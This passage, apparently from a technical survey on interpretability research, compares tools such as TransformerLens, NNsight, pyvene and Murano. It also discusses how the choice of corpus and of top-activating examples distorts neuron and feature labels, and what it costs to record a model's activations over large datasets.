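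pyvene (2024) takes a third approach, in which the user writes interventions as configuration. For each intervention, the user specifies a layer, a component such as the feed-forward output, and an operation such as replacing or adding a vector. pyvene then attaches the hooks and returns the outputs along with any activations the user asked for. Other researchers can reuse a configuration without reading a long script, and an intervention can include parameters to train, such as a direction to search for. An experiment that doesn't fit the available settings takes more work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe pyvene as operating at a higher level of abstraction than NNsight, and it can also run on top of NNsight.

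Speed used to matter little in choosing among these libraries. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran activation patching on 32 Mary-and-John sentences in Llama 3.1 8B, TransformerLens, NNsight, pyvene and the smaller library baukit each took 0.33 to 0.35 seconds. TransformerLens took about 21 seconds to load the model, while the others took 4.5 to 6, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. Version 3.0 doesn't convert them by default, so the gap in loading time may have closed.

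Newer tools are designed to run large models faster. *vLLM-Lens* reports running 8 to 44 times faster than existing alternatives on a single GPU, and the tool can split a model across many GPUs in several ways. Unless users write extra code, it is less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens, and the paper notes that a planned version of NNsight would close the speed gap. NNsight now includes a wrapper for vLLM, a fast inference engine. Better support for large models would fill a need. Of the papers since February 2023 in a survey by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%.

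### Working with features

SAELens (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) trains sparse autoencoders, loads ones that other people have trained, and helps analyse their features. Training takes a model and a large body of text and produces a dictionary of features. A trained autoencoder then converts activations into feature strengths.

Delphi takes a trained dictionary and a set of texts and returns a written label for each feature, with scores for how well the label fits. One score comes from detection, described earlier, and another from fuzzing, in which a judge sees a text with some tokens highlighted and decides whether the feature is active on them. Delphi doesn't train the dictionary or measure how much a feature affects the model's output.

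Neuronpedia is a website, so it needs no installation. For the models and dictionaries on the site, its pages show each feature's label and the texts on which the feature is most active. Visitors can also use a feature to steer some models. The team released the site's code as open source in March 2025. According to the project's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site added pages in 2026 for natural language autoencoders (May), HeadVis, a viewer for attention heads (June), and the Jacobian lens (July). In August the team released interp-engine, its own software for running such methods.

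### Whole workflows

Interpreto (December 2025) and Murano (August 2026) each combine several of these jobs. Interpreto has an attribution module and a concept module. The attribution module takes a Hugging Face model and a text and returns attribution scores by any of ten methods, along with insertion and deletion tests. The concept module carries out the four dictionary-learning steps described earlier. Both modules cover classifiers and text generators, and the concept module also covers encoder–decoder models and models that fill in masked words. The developers have tested Interpreto on more than 15 architectures, from BERT to Qwen3.

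Poché and colleagues demonstrate the second module on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. In under three minutes on an ordinary graphics card, they saved the activations on 100 news articles, learned 20 concepts with semi-NMF and had GPT-4.1-nano label them. The first ten labels included "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References", which are hard to tell apart. The developers acknowledge that such labels can be vague and redundant. They add that a concept may be uninterpretable because of the model, the dictionary or the labelling, and that there is no good way to tell which. Interpreto makes the workflow easy to run, but the results still need the tests described earlier. It doesn't offer probes yet, and its developers don't plan to add circuit discovery.

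Murano is a library for causal experiments on language models. Each experiment is a list of steps that can load prompts, record activations, calculate attributions, patch or ablate components, steer the model and evaluate the outcome. Murano supports Hugging Face transformers whose modules nnterp can rename, although some steps work on fewer models. Patching every head in the Mary-and-John task took 17 statements in Murano and 35 in NNsight, though Bayat Makou and colleagues note that these counts don't measure how easy either library is to use.

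### How the developers compare the libraries

The table combines comparisons from the Interpreto and Murano papers. Each library's developers made their own comparison, in which only their library has every capability listed. The middle column applies only to the Murano comparison, which distinguishes built-in features from those that need the user's own code or a companion package.

| Library | Built in | Needs extra code or another package | Not supported or not found |
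|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpreto paper** | | | |
| Interpreto | Classification, generation, faithfulness tests, interactive view, choice of unit | | |
| Captum | Classification, generation, faithfulness tests | | Interactive view, choice of unit |
| SHAP | Classification, generation, interactive view | | Faithfulness tests, choice of unit |
| Ferret | Classification, faithfulness tests | | Generation, interactive view, choice of unit |
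| Inseq | Generation | | Classification, faithfulness tests, interactive view, choice of unit |
| **Murano paper** | | | |
| Murano | Recording, attribution, patching, attention, steering, SAEs, probing | | |
| TransformerLens | Recording, attribution, patching, attention | Steering, SAEs, probing | |
| nnterp | Recording, attribution, patching, steering | Attention, SAEs, probing | |
| NNsight | Recording, patching | Attribution, attention, steering, SAEs, probing | |
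| pyvene | Recording, patching, steering, SAEs | Attention, probing | Attribution |
| SAELens | Recording, SAEs | Attribution, patching, attention, steering | Probing |
| Neuronpedia | Recording, steering, SAEs, probing | Attribution | Patching, attention |

"Choice of unit" means the user can get scores by token, word or sentence. "Attribution" in the Murano rows means estimating how much attention heads and feed-forward blocks contribute to the output, not how much each input word does.

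How the libraries compare depends heavily on the choice of columns. The Interpreto paper also compares libraries on the steps of its own concept workflow, and it credits NNsight, nnterp and TransformerLens only with the first step, splitting the model to save its activations. Its appendix mentions Inseq's visualisations, but the table doesn't count them because the relevant column covers only interactive views of generated text. Gabriele Sarti, the lead author of the Inseq paper, is also an author of the Interpreto paper, so the low score probably doesn't come from unfamiliarity with Inseq. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked public documentation in August 2026 and say that their comparison doesn't assess quality, usability or performance. A library with fewer entries in the second column may still be the better choice for one of the entries it has.

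### Why results do not move between libraries

TransformerLens, NNsight and SAELens may use different names for the same part of a model. A researcher who finds an important head with TransformerLens may therefore need to translate its name to examine it with NNsight and then compare it with features from SAELens. Names also differ within TransformerLens. The queries in layer 5 are `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` in the older loader and `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` in the newer one, where the old name is available as an alias in compatibility mode.

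Libraries also differ in how they format data. GPT-2 computes its queries, keys and values with a single matrix, so the original model returns them as one vector of 2,304 numbers per token. According to *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, TransformerLens can also split this vector into three arrays with a separate axis for heads. In NNsight, some modules return a plain array, while others return several arrays and the user has to pick the right one. Attribution libraries can also differ in their settings. Interpreto explains raw logits by default, and for gradient methods it multiplies each gradient by the input, so its scores don't measure the same thing as scores that explain probabilities or leave out the multiplication.

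Two libraries can even return different numbers for the same activation in the same model. The older TransformerLens loader changes the weights by default in ways that preserve the model's predictions. Layer normalisation rescales the stream to $\hat x$, then multiplies it by learned weights $\gamma$ and adds a bias $\beta$. The next matrix $W$, with bias $b$, can absorb both:

$$W(\gamma \odot \hat x + \beta) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\big)\,\hat x + (W\beta + b)$$

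The loader also centres what each part writes to the residual stream. For example, a stream of $(3, 1, 2)$ in the original model has mean 2, so it becomes $(1, -1, 0)$. In a model like GPT-2, the next layer gives the same result for both, because layer normalisation subtracts the mean. But a probe with weights $(1, 1, 0)$ outputs 4 for the original stream and 0 for the centred one. If outputs above 2 count as "true", the probe's classification differs between the two libraries. The loader also centres the logits, turning $(5, 3, 1)$ into $(2, 0, -2)$, which changes their raw values but not the probabilities or the differences between logits.

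TransformerLens 3.0 no longer changes a model's weights when loading it, unless the user calls `enable_compatibility_mode()`. According to the migration guide, this is the biggest change in behaviour. A probe trained on activations from the old loader may therefore fail on activations from the new one, even when the model and text are the same.

The operations also have to run in the right order. A script has to rank the heads before it can patch the highest-ranked ones, and it has to collect activations from the second prompt before inserting them into the first. When each operation comes from a different library, the user has to connect them, and a mistake may show up only as a strange result. One proposed remedy is a shared file format. The *National Deep Inference Fabric* (NDIF) page on GitHub lists inif, a small project described as an interchange format for interpretability data, although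 it is meant for NDIF's own tools.

### Murano's addresses and declared inputs

Murano gives parts of the model standard addresses, called Nodes. For example, `L5.self_attn.h3.Q@p-1` means the query of head 3 in layer 5 at the last token position. A step that selects heads stores their addresses, and an ablation or patching step can then read them without conversion. The address includes the head's index, so the user doesn't need to know which entries in a longer vector belong to that head.

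Each step also declares which named results it reads and writes, and can specify their types. For example, a logit-lens step reads `prompts` and writes `logit_lens`. Just before a step runs, Murano checks that its inputs exist and have the declared types. It can also check a whole list of steps without running the model, which catches a step placed too early. If two steps would write to the same name, Murano warns that the second result will replace the first.

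These checks have gaps. Murano doesn't check that a step's output has the declared type, and the advance check assumes that no earlier results exist. Some steps reject parts of an address. For example, only path patching accepts the field for queries, keys and values. The recording step takes the layer, module and position as separate arguments instead of an address. Murano recognises a few common names for module outputs but stores any other name as given, so an address with such a name may work for only one architecture. A position such as "the last token" can also refer to different words when tokenizers or padding differ.

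The standard format doesn't extend to other libraries either. Murano runs models only through nnterp and NNsight, so it doesn't accept a TransformerLens model directly. It runs steps one after another, uses one GPU by default and can need a lot of memory when a study keeps many activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave agents that use tools or have persistent memory to future work. They also didn't test whether addresses reduce mistakes or save time, so the case for them is based on the design and a few worked examples.

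### Which projects are still active?

NNsight and Neuronpedia were active in late 2026. The nnsight package page lists version 0.8.4, released on 23 November, and Neuronpedia's blog had a new post on 15 October. Murano appeared in August, and the vLLM wrapper and interp-engine suggest that developers are still working on faster access to internals.

TransformerLens had its largest release in April, two months after Larson took over as primary maintainer. SAELens, which depends on TransformerLens, had reached version 6.43.0 by May. Its depscope page, *sae-lens*, lists only one maintainer, so a change in one volunteer's circumstances could affect many users. nnterp has moved to the NDIF team, whose GitHub page in April showed that it was last updated early that month.

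The older browsing and probing tools are riskier for new work. AllenNLP Interpret depends on AllenNLP, which the Allen Institute for AI stopped developing in 2022. BertViz, Ecco, diagNNose and NeuroX also predate most current models, so a user should check that a tool loads the intended model before planning a study around it.

Updates to actively maintained libraries can also break old experiments. TransformerLens' *Model Tables* says that the next major version will remove the older loader, which many published notebooks use. Rerunning those notebooks will require a 3.x version or earlier. Researchers publishing new results should record the library version and weight-processing settings along with the model's name.

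## Why do findings from one small dataset mislead?

Two researchers can use the same model, library and settings and still reach different conclusions about a neuron if they run the model on different texts. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows how large the difference can be.

### One neuron, three apparent meanings

They interpreted neurons by reading the sentences on which each one was most active. For each sentence, they saved BERT's last-layer activation at a marker that opens the text. This is a vector of 768 numbers that people often use to represent the whole sentence, and they treated each number as a neuron. They did this for 624,712 sentences from four corpora. The last column shows what the strongest examples for neuron 221 had in common:

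| Corpus | Sentences | Neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Historical events, in sentences that open with a date |
| Online novels | 198,085 | Characters taking an object out of a bag or pocket |
| Random Wikipedia text | 203,736 | Not reported |

Someone with only the Quora questions would have labelled this a neuron for song meanings, and the examples would have seemed to confirm the label.

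In one experiment, two annotators read each list of ten sentences without knowing how it was chosen. Some lists contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction, and some contained random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of the random lists. The lists for neurons and random directions therefore did tend to contain patterns, but the patterns often changed with the corpus. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora, although the sample was only 25 neurons.

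Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main causes. First, each corpus occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activation. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be near one another and share a topic, whether or not the direction represents that topic. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in Italy are German-speaking and in the Alps, and the ten northernmost in Brazil are in the Amazon region, but "north" doesn't mean German-speaking, Alpine or Amazonian.

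The evidence for the second cause is weaker. The strongest examples resembled close neighbours more when annotators had found a pattern than when they hadn't, but the overlap was small in both cases (0.026 and 0.010, on a scale from 0 to 1). The annotators were a third source of error, since some saw patterns much more readily than others.

Merging the corpora into one large dataset would not solve the problem. In 62% of the comparisons between two corpora on the same neuron, every entry in one top-ten list was stronger than every entry in the other, so a merged top-ten list would contain entries from only one corpus. It is better to keep a separate list for each corpus.

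Some of what the neurons encoded did hold across all four corpora. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single corpus, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron–token pairs. It was true in all four corpora for only 1.9%, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

Evaluations of sparse autoencoder features are also sensitive to the choice of corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored automatic labels for about 250 features in each of two models, using web text, Wikipedia, code and the Pile, a large mixed corpus. For the smaller model, Pythia-160M, the average detection score hardly changed between corpora (0.655 to 0.688). But the ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4, a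 web corpus, no more than two random sets would. Differences in content are a poor explanation for this, although they can legitimately affect results when, for example, a code feature is tested on Wikipedia. Van der Ben and colleagues regard the Pile and C4 as similar, and drawing new examples from the same corpus changed the top ten about as much. Small samples may be part of the cause, since each corpus contributed only 10,000 snippets of 32 tokens.

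The corpus can even determine whether a feature seems to be in use. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B and found that 15% of the features in a dictionary of 131,000 never activated. Only 1% never activated on the Pile, which was closer to the dictionary's training data, so many of the features that seemed dead on the web text do activate on other text.

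### What the strongest examples leave out

Even in a well-chosen corpus, the texts that activate a unit most are unusual by definition. If a neuron is active on a million tokens and we read the top 20, we have seen only 0.002% of the tokens that activate it, and the least typical ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, compares naming a feature after its top examples to calling water "the drowning liquid".

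In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much the images that activate a neuron most strongly matter in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a neuron's total effect. Each mattered about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 images were too few to make up much of the total. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

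A neuron's weaker activations sometimes have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Neuron 140 responded to birds at every activation level, although the kind of bird varied, so its top examples would have given roughly the right idea.

These percentages may not carry over to language models, where features are active on far fewer inputs. They need not conflict with the finding of Tigges and colleagues that a language model relies mostly on its strongest activations, because a neuron can be among the strongest on a token while being far below its own maximum. Tigges and colleagues compared different neurons on the same token, whereas this experiment compares different inputs to the same neuron.

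Researchers can avoid this problem by reading examples from the whole range. One way is to sort a unit's activations by strength, divide them into ten equal groups (deciles), and sample from each. Anthropic's *headvis* does this for attention heads and numbers the groups from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strongest).

Some displays instead use bands of equal width, which can overrepresent strong activations when they are rare. Suppose a feature's activations go up to 10, but 95% of them are below 1. If a display shows five examples from each of ten equal-width bands, 45 of the 50 examples come from the strongest 5% of activations. With deciles, at least 45 would come from the activations below 1. Equal-width bands are useful for seeing how the feature's meaning changes with activation strength, and deciles for seeing what the feature usually does. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests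 printing the share of activations next to each band, which would prevent most misreadings.

Sampling more widely can make labels less informative. Paulo and colleagues had a language model label more than 500 features from different selections of examples, then tested each label on 100 active texts, ten from each activation decile, and 100 inactive ones. Labels based on the top examples were concise and good at ruling out inactive texts, but they missed many weaker activations. Labels based on the whole range covered more activations but were sometimes too broad to be informative. Testing only on the strongest examples would not have revealed this trade-off.

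As a compromise, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range. It tests the labels on separate articles. In some of the texts where the labelled feature is inactive, a similar feature is active, which makes those texts harder to rule out.

Neither kind of example reveals gaps in a feature's coverage, such as those caused by absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for these gaps. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activated a feature, but no label for it, and asked for ten similar texts. They then checked how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with high interpretability scores, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

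People rated 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the original examples, close to the 83% for texts that did activate it, so the generated texts don't seem to be at fault. Only about 6% of the features had this problem, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and those that stopped responding when the text was shortened, so the share in the full dictionary could be quite different.

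### Three attention heads on ordinary text

Researchers often name attention heads after the task on which they found them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, May 2026) examined what heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including two that earlier studies had named this way, did on ordinary text.

One early attention head was known for measuring line width. At each line break it attends to the previous line break, which helps the model keep track of the current line's length. On ordinary text the head also does two unrelated things. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It does the same with long words that are split, such as "interpretability" into "interpret" and "ability". These three behaviours accounted for most of the examples that Luger and colleagues looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed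 three separate clusters, which makes it unlikely that the behaviours are all the same one. A stronger test would be to split the head into three and check that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this yet.

In the natural examples, the head seemed to join the two pieces of any year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues checked this by trying different years in one fixed sentence, and the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They don't know why it stops there, and neither the attention patterns nor the features involved had shown any sign of a limit. Broad data showed that the head handles years, but Luger and colleagues found out which years only by running a very narrow test.

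The second head was known for selecting the right answer to multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, and none of the head's strongest examples there was one. The examples included a sentiment-classification function and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the head seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and copy it to where the model was about to use it. Selecting a multiple-choice answer would be one instance of this behavior.

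Luger and colleagues think this head has a single, general function, but they aren't sure. Its activations formed one continuous cloud instead of clusters. The head also treats the feature for "correct answer" much like other features for relevant content, even though these features are nearly unrelated in the residual stream. However, they analysed only a handful of examples, and "relevant content" is too vague to test. With a precise description, one could check thousands of texts and count the exceptions.

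The third head, in the middle layers, attended mostly between places, people and teams, with no obvious rule. Luger and colleagues wrote their own sentences to find one. At "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although Modrić was the one who played for Real Madrid. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, when one of them was not. In 98% of these, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random attention would have favored the foreign city 20% of the time.

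This effect comes from the head's weights. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities are slightly similar (average cosine similarity of 0.17). After the head turns them into queries and keys, their similarity drops to −0.47, while the similarity between a country and foreign cities is near zero (0.01). The head therefore suppresses attention between related things.

The pattern was much less consistent in ordinary text. Some of the head's examples were not about places, and others linked places in the same region. In one text about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. So the rule did apply in a way, although nobody could have seen this from the words alone. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia",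 the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But when they substituted the other 51 African countries, the median attention was only 0.27, so being a country other than Zambia explains only part of the original 0.87.

The 98% result shows that the mechanism exists, but it is little evidence of how much of the head's behavior the mechanism explains. A researcher with only the 185 sentences would have called this an odd-one-out head and thought it fully explained, while one with only the ordinary text would probably have got no further than "places and people". It makes sense to start with broad data to see what needs explaining, use narrow prompts to isolate a rule, then return to broad data to count how often the rule holds. Luger and colleagues completed only the first two steps for this head.

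In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced Neuronpedia pages for over 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, so many more heads can now be studied this way. All the examples on these pages come from a version of the Pile, so any pattern in them still needs to be checked on other text.

### When a narrow dataset is the right choice

A million random web pages are a bad dataset for studying how a model answers multiple-choice questions, because they contain so few of them. Adding recipes or source code would not have improved Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary-and-John sentences. A company that uses a model only to sort insurance claims should study it on insurance claims. A narrow dataset is enough if the conclusion is equally narrow. The Mary-and-John sentences can support the claim that head 9.9 copies the right name in those sentences, but calling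 the head "a name mover" suggests that it does this everywhere.

Findings from narrow data sometimes extend further. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that was found on a single sentence template but also works on other templates and on natural sentences. Most small changes to the original template made little difference, but adding an adverb before the verb did. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) identified four induction heads on synthetic text that also matter on web text. Induction heads continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. Where the web text repeated itself, removing these four heads did 7.5 times as much damage to the model's top predictions as removing random heads from the same layers. This shows that the heads also continue repeated sequences in natural text, though they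 may have other functions too.

Synthetic text can also make an attention head's function look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues found an induction head that matches rhymes instead of repeated words. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break that followed "dream". Strings of repeated random tokens, a common test for induction heads, can't reveal this behavior because they contain no rhymes.

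Even a narrow claim usually covers more than the prompts tested, so it's important to vary whatever the claim leaves open. Wording is one example, as the circuits for the Mary-and-John task showed. In Gemma-2 2B, Franco and colleagues found heads that belonged to the circuits for two similar templates but responded to almost unrelated signals in each. The choice of examples also matters. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the roles assigned to heads agreed across draws of examples for 77% to 87% of heads, while the roles of the rest depended on the sample.

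The effect of prompt length on a finding is easy to overlook. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports a simple formula for how much attention certain heads give to matching positions in a prompt. The formula fitted short prompts well, but with the same constants it failed on longer ones. Each head divided a roughly fixed amount of attention among all the matches, so each additional match left less for the others.

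## What does it take to record a model's internals over a large dataset?

To count how often a rule holds on ordinary text, a researcher has to run the model on millions or billions of tokens and save its activations. The recordings can be enormous, and the fastest software for running models makes it easy to save the wrong numbers without noticing.

### The storage sum

Take a model with 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, and save each number in two bytes. One token then takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes per layer, or 8 KiB (1 KiB is 1,024 bytes, and MiB, GiB, TiB and PiB are each 1,024 times the unit before). All 32 layers take 256 KiB per token, and a billion tokens take about 262 TB:

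$$10^9 \times 32 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.62 \times 10^{14} \text{ bytes}$$

*Llama Scope* (2024), a project that trained sparse autoencoders on a model of this shape, puts the text at 2 bytes per token, so the activations of a single layer take up 4,096 times as much space. The total above covers only the residual stream. There are typically four times as many feed-forward neurons as residual stream dimensions, so saving them too would add about a petabyte (1,000 TB).

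Full attention patterns take far more storage than the residual stream. For a text of 1,024 tokens, each head produces a table of 1,024 × 1,024 weights, which takes 2 MiB. With 32 heads in each of 32 layers, that makes 2 GiB for one text, compared with 256 MiB for its residual stream. Heads can't attend to later tokens, so nearly half of the weights are always zero, and leaving them out almost halves the total. The storage still grows with the square of the text's length. At 8,192 tokens, the full patterns take 128 GiB and the residual stream takes 2 GiB.

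Fast software often doesn't produce these tables, because fused attention kernels compute a head's output without ever holding the whole attention pattern in memory (ProjectDMX, *Beyond Hidden States*). *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead saves the queries and keys and recomputes the attention weights later, only for the heads needed. If queries and keys have 128 numbers each, this takes 512 KiB per head instead of 2 MiB for a 1,024-token text, and 4 MiB instead of 128 MiB for an 8,192-token text. The paper's example configuration for detecting malicious instructions in a prompt lists 41 heads and saves queries only at the last token.

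### How large are published collections?

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) saved about 20 PiB of activations to train more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's open Gemma 2 models. It recorded three sites in each layer (the attention heads' outputs, the feed-forward output and the residual stream) and used four bytes per number. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) needed much less storage for a small Llama model, and *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) needed even less for a searchable collection from one layer.

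| Collection | Tokens | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | 8 billion | One site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B | About 100 TiB |
| Lieberum and colleagues | 8 billion | All sites and layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B | About 17 PiB |
| Draye and colleagues | 300 million | Activations from all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B | About 20 TB, or 4 TB compressed |
| Balasubramanian and Feizi | 26 million | Residual stream in one layer of Gemma 2 9B | About 0.19 TB, calculated from the vector length |

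Gemma Scope's successor was even larger. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data but doesn't specify how much of this was activations. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also called *Gemma Scope 2*, lists the same three sites in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

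Few studies need anything like this much. Training a large dictionary takes billions of examples, whereas a probe may need only a few thousand.

### Recording fewer layers and positions

The easiest way to reduce storage is to record only the token positions that the research question requires. For a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, keeping one position per text, such as the final full stop, reduces storage from 262 TB to 262 GB, even with all 32 layers. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), which studies when reasoning models decide to use a tool, keeps only the position just before the reasoning, the reasoning's first and last tokens, and a few positions at fixed percentages of the way through it.

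Recording only part of a model's internals risks choosing the wrong part. The truth probes of Poulis and colleagues systematically misjudged negated statements in early layers but handled them well in middle layers, so recording layer 6 alone would have supported the wrong conclusion. A pilot study that records every layer and position reduces this risk by helping to choose what to record from the full dataset. For a thousand texts of 1,024 tokens each, the pilot recording takes about 268 GB, which fits on one ordinary disk.

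Pooling keeps one average for a whole stretch of text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), another study of tool use, averages each recorded layer's activations over the last 32 tokens before an action. It records only six layers of one model and four of another, partly to keep the recording manageable while the model runs. Averaging preserves signals that last throughout a passage but dilutes brief ones. If a feature has strength 5 on one token in a thousand and is otherwise inactive, its average is 0.005. Averaging also discards order, so the result can't show which of two names had which activation.

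In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) probed models that take images as well as text. Storing the activations for every image patch from dozens of layers was infeasible, so they averaged over the patches. This limits the conclusions, because if a probe on the average can't detect which way a pedestrian is facing, the information may still be in the arrangement of the patches. For such questions, they averaged the left and right parts of the image separately and joined the two vectors, which doubles the storage but keeps enough of the layout to tell left from right.

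### Lower precision

Using two bytes per number instead of four halves the storage, and for many purposes the loss is small. Balasubramanian and Feizi found no measurable loss in the quality of their searches. One byte is riskier because a single large value can cause small ones to be rounded to zero. In the simplest version, the largest absolute value in a layer becomes 127, and the other values are scaled by the same factor and rounded. If the largest value is 12.7, the steps are 0.1 apart and 0.31 becomes 0.3. If a single dimension reaches 1,270, the steps are 10 apart and every value near 1 becomes zero.

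Draye and colleagues combined one-byte numbers with ordinary file compression, which reduced storage by a factor of up to 3.6 with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. (Their example of 20 TB shrinking to about 4 TB implies a factor of five, so the figures are only approximate.) That error may be acceptable for training a dictionary on strong activations, but the method is a bad choice for studying weak ones because rounding removes small values first.

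### Statistics computed on the fly

Some questions don't require storing activations at all. While the model runs, a program can update a count $n$, a sum of the activations $h$, and a sum of their products, then throw each activation away. At the end,

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i, \qquad C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top - \bar h\,\bar h^\top$$

The covariance matrix $C$ is enough for principal component analysis. Keeping a separate sum for each label also gives the direction of a mass-mean probe. For 4,096 dimensions, the sum of products takes 128 MiB per layer at eight bytes per number, or 4 GiB for 32 layers, regardless of how many tokens the dataset has.

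For features, Draye and colleagues stream around 10 million tokens through the model and keep a running list of the texts that activate each feature most. As the neurons in BERT showed, the strongest examples alone can be misleading, so it's worth keeping a random sample too. Reservoir sampling does this even when the size of the dataset isn't known in advance. The program stores the first $k$ activations of a feature. After that, it stores the $n$th activation with probability $k/n$, replacing one of the $k$ stored activations at random. Every activation is equally likely to be in the final sample, which the researcher can sort into deciles.

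The drawback is that researchers have to choose the statistics beforehand. They can't use a covariance matrix to find which text produced an unusual activation or to train a nonlinear probe. Answering a question that the saved statistics don't cover requires another run over the whole dataset.

### Storing or recomputing

Whether to store activations or recompute them depends mainly on how often the researcher will use them. Suppose one pass over the dataset costs $c$ to compute, $w$ to write to disk and $r$ to read back. Using the activations $n$ times costs $c + w + nr$ with storage and $nc$ without, so storage is cheaper when

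$$n > \frac{c + w}{c - r}$$

With made-up costs of 10, 5 and 1, the threshold is 1.7, so storing activations costs less overall than regenerating them if they are used at least twice. Lieberum and colleagues stored their activations because they trained many autoencoders on the same ones. They estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once.

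Storing activations only helps if the disks can supply them fast enough. Training one autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without delays required reading more than 1 GiB per second, so Lieberum and colleagues had several training jobs share each stream of data. *Llama Scope* recomputed activations instead of storing them because of its infrastructure. The language model fills a buffer with activations, the autoencoder draws them out in random order, and the language model refills the buffer once it is half empty. Shuffling matters because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations.

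Recomputing also works for text that the model wrote itself. *Therefore I am. I Think* first generates the text with vLLM, then runs the finished text through the model once with hooks attached. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to its position, so in principle this single pass gives the same activations as generating the text token by token. In practice, activations can differ slightly between programs. Schmitt-Ulms warns in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that such mismatches between vLLM and the Transformers library could cause bugs when people generate with one and record with the other.

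### Why fast serving software causes errors

An ordinary PyTorch script processes a fixed batch of texts, so it is easy to tell which activation belongs to which token. Serving software such as vLLM instead handles many requests at once, and they can join or leave at every step. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for reading activations inside vLLM and explains what can go wrong.

At each step, vLLM joins the tokens of all scheduled requests into one array with a row per token. It may split a long prompt over several steps, while a request that is already generating contributes only one row. A step might look like this, counting from zero:

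| Request | Tokens already processed | Tokens in this step | Rows in the array | Positions in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 0–3 | 0–3 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5–7 | 4–6 |

A script that treats the array as one text would save B's activation as that of A's fifth token. If each request contributes one token in the next step, C moves to row 2. Undercurrent therefore reads vLLM's schedule at every step. If a request already has $c$ processed tokens and its rows begin at $s$, then row $s + i$ holds position $c + i$ of that request.

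The array may also contain the wrong quantity. In Llama-type models, vLLM delays adding the feed-forward output to the residual stream because combining the addition with the next layer's normalisation is faster. Each layer therefore returns two arrays, the feed-forward output and the residual stream without it. A naive hook saves the first array as if it were the residual stream. Both arrays have the same shape, so the mistake raises no error. A probe might work fairly well on the saved array, since the feed-forward output also carries information about the text. Undercurrent adds the two arrays and stores the sum in a new one, because vLLM later overwrites the originals. GPT-2's layers return a single array, which needs no correction.

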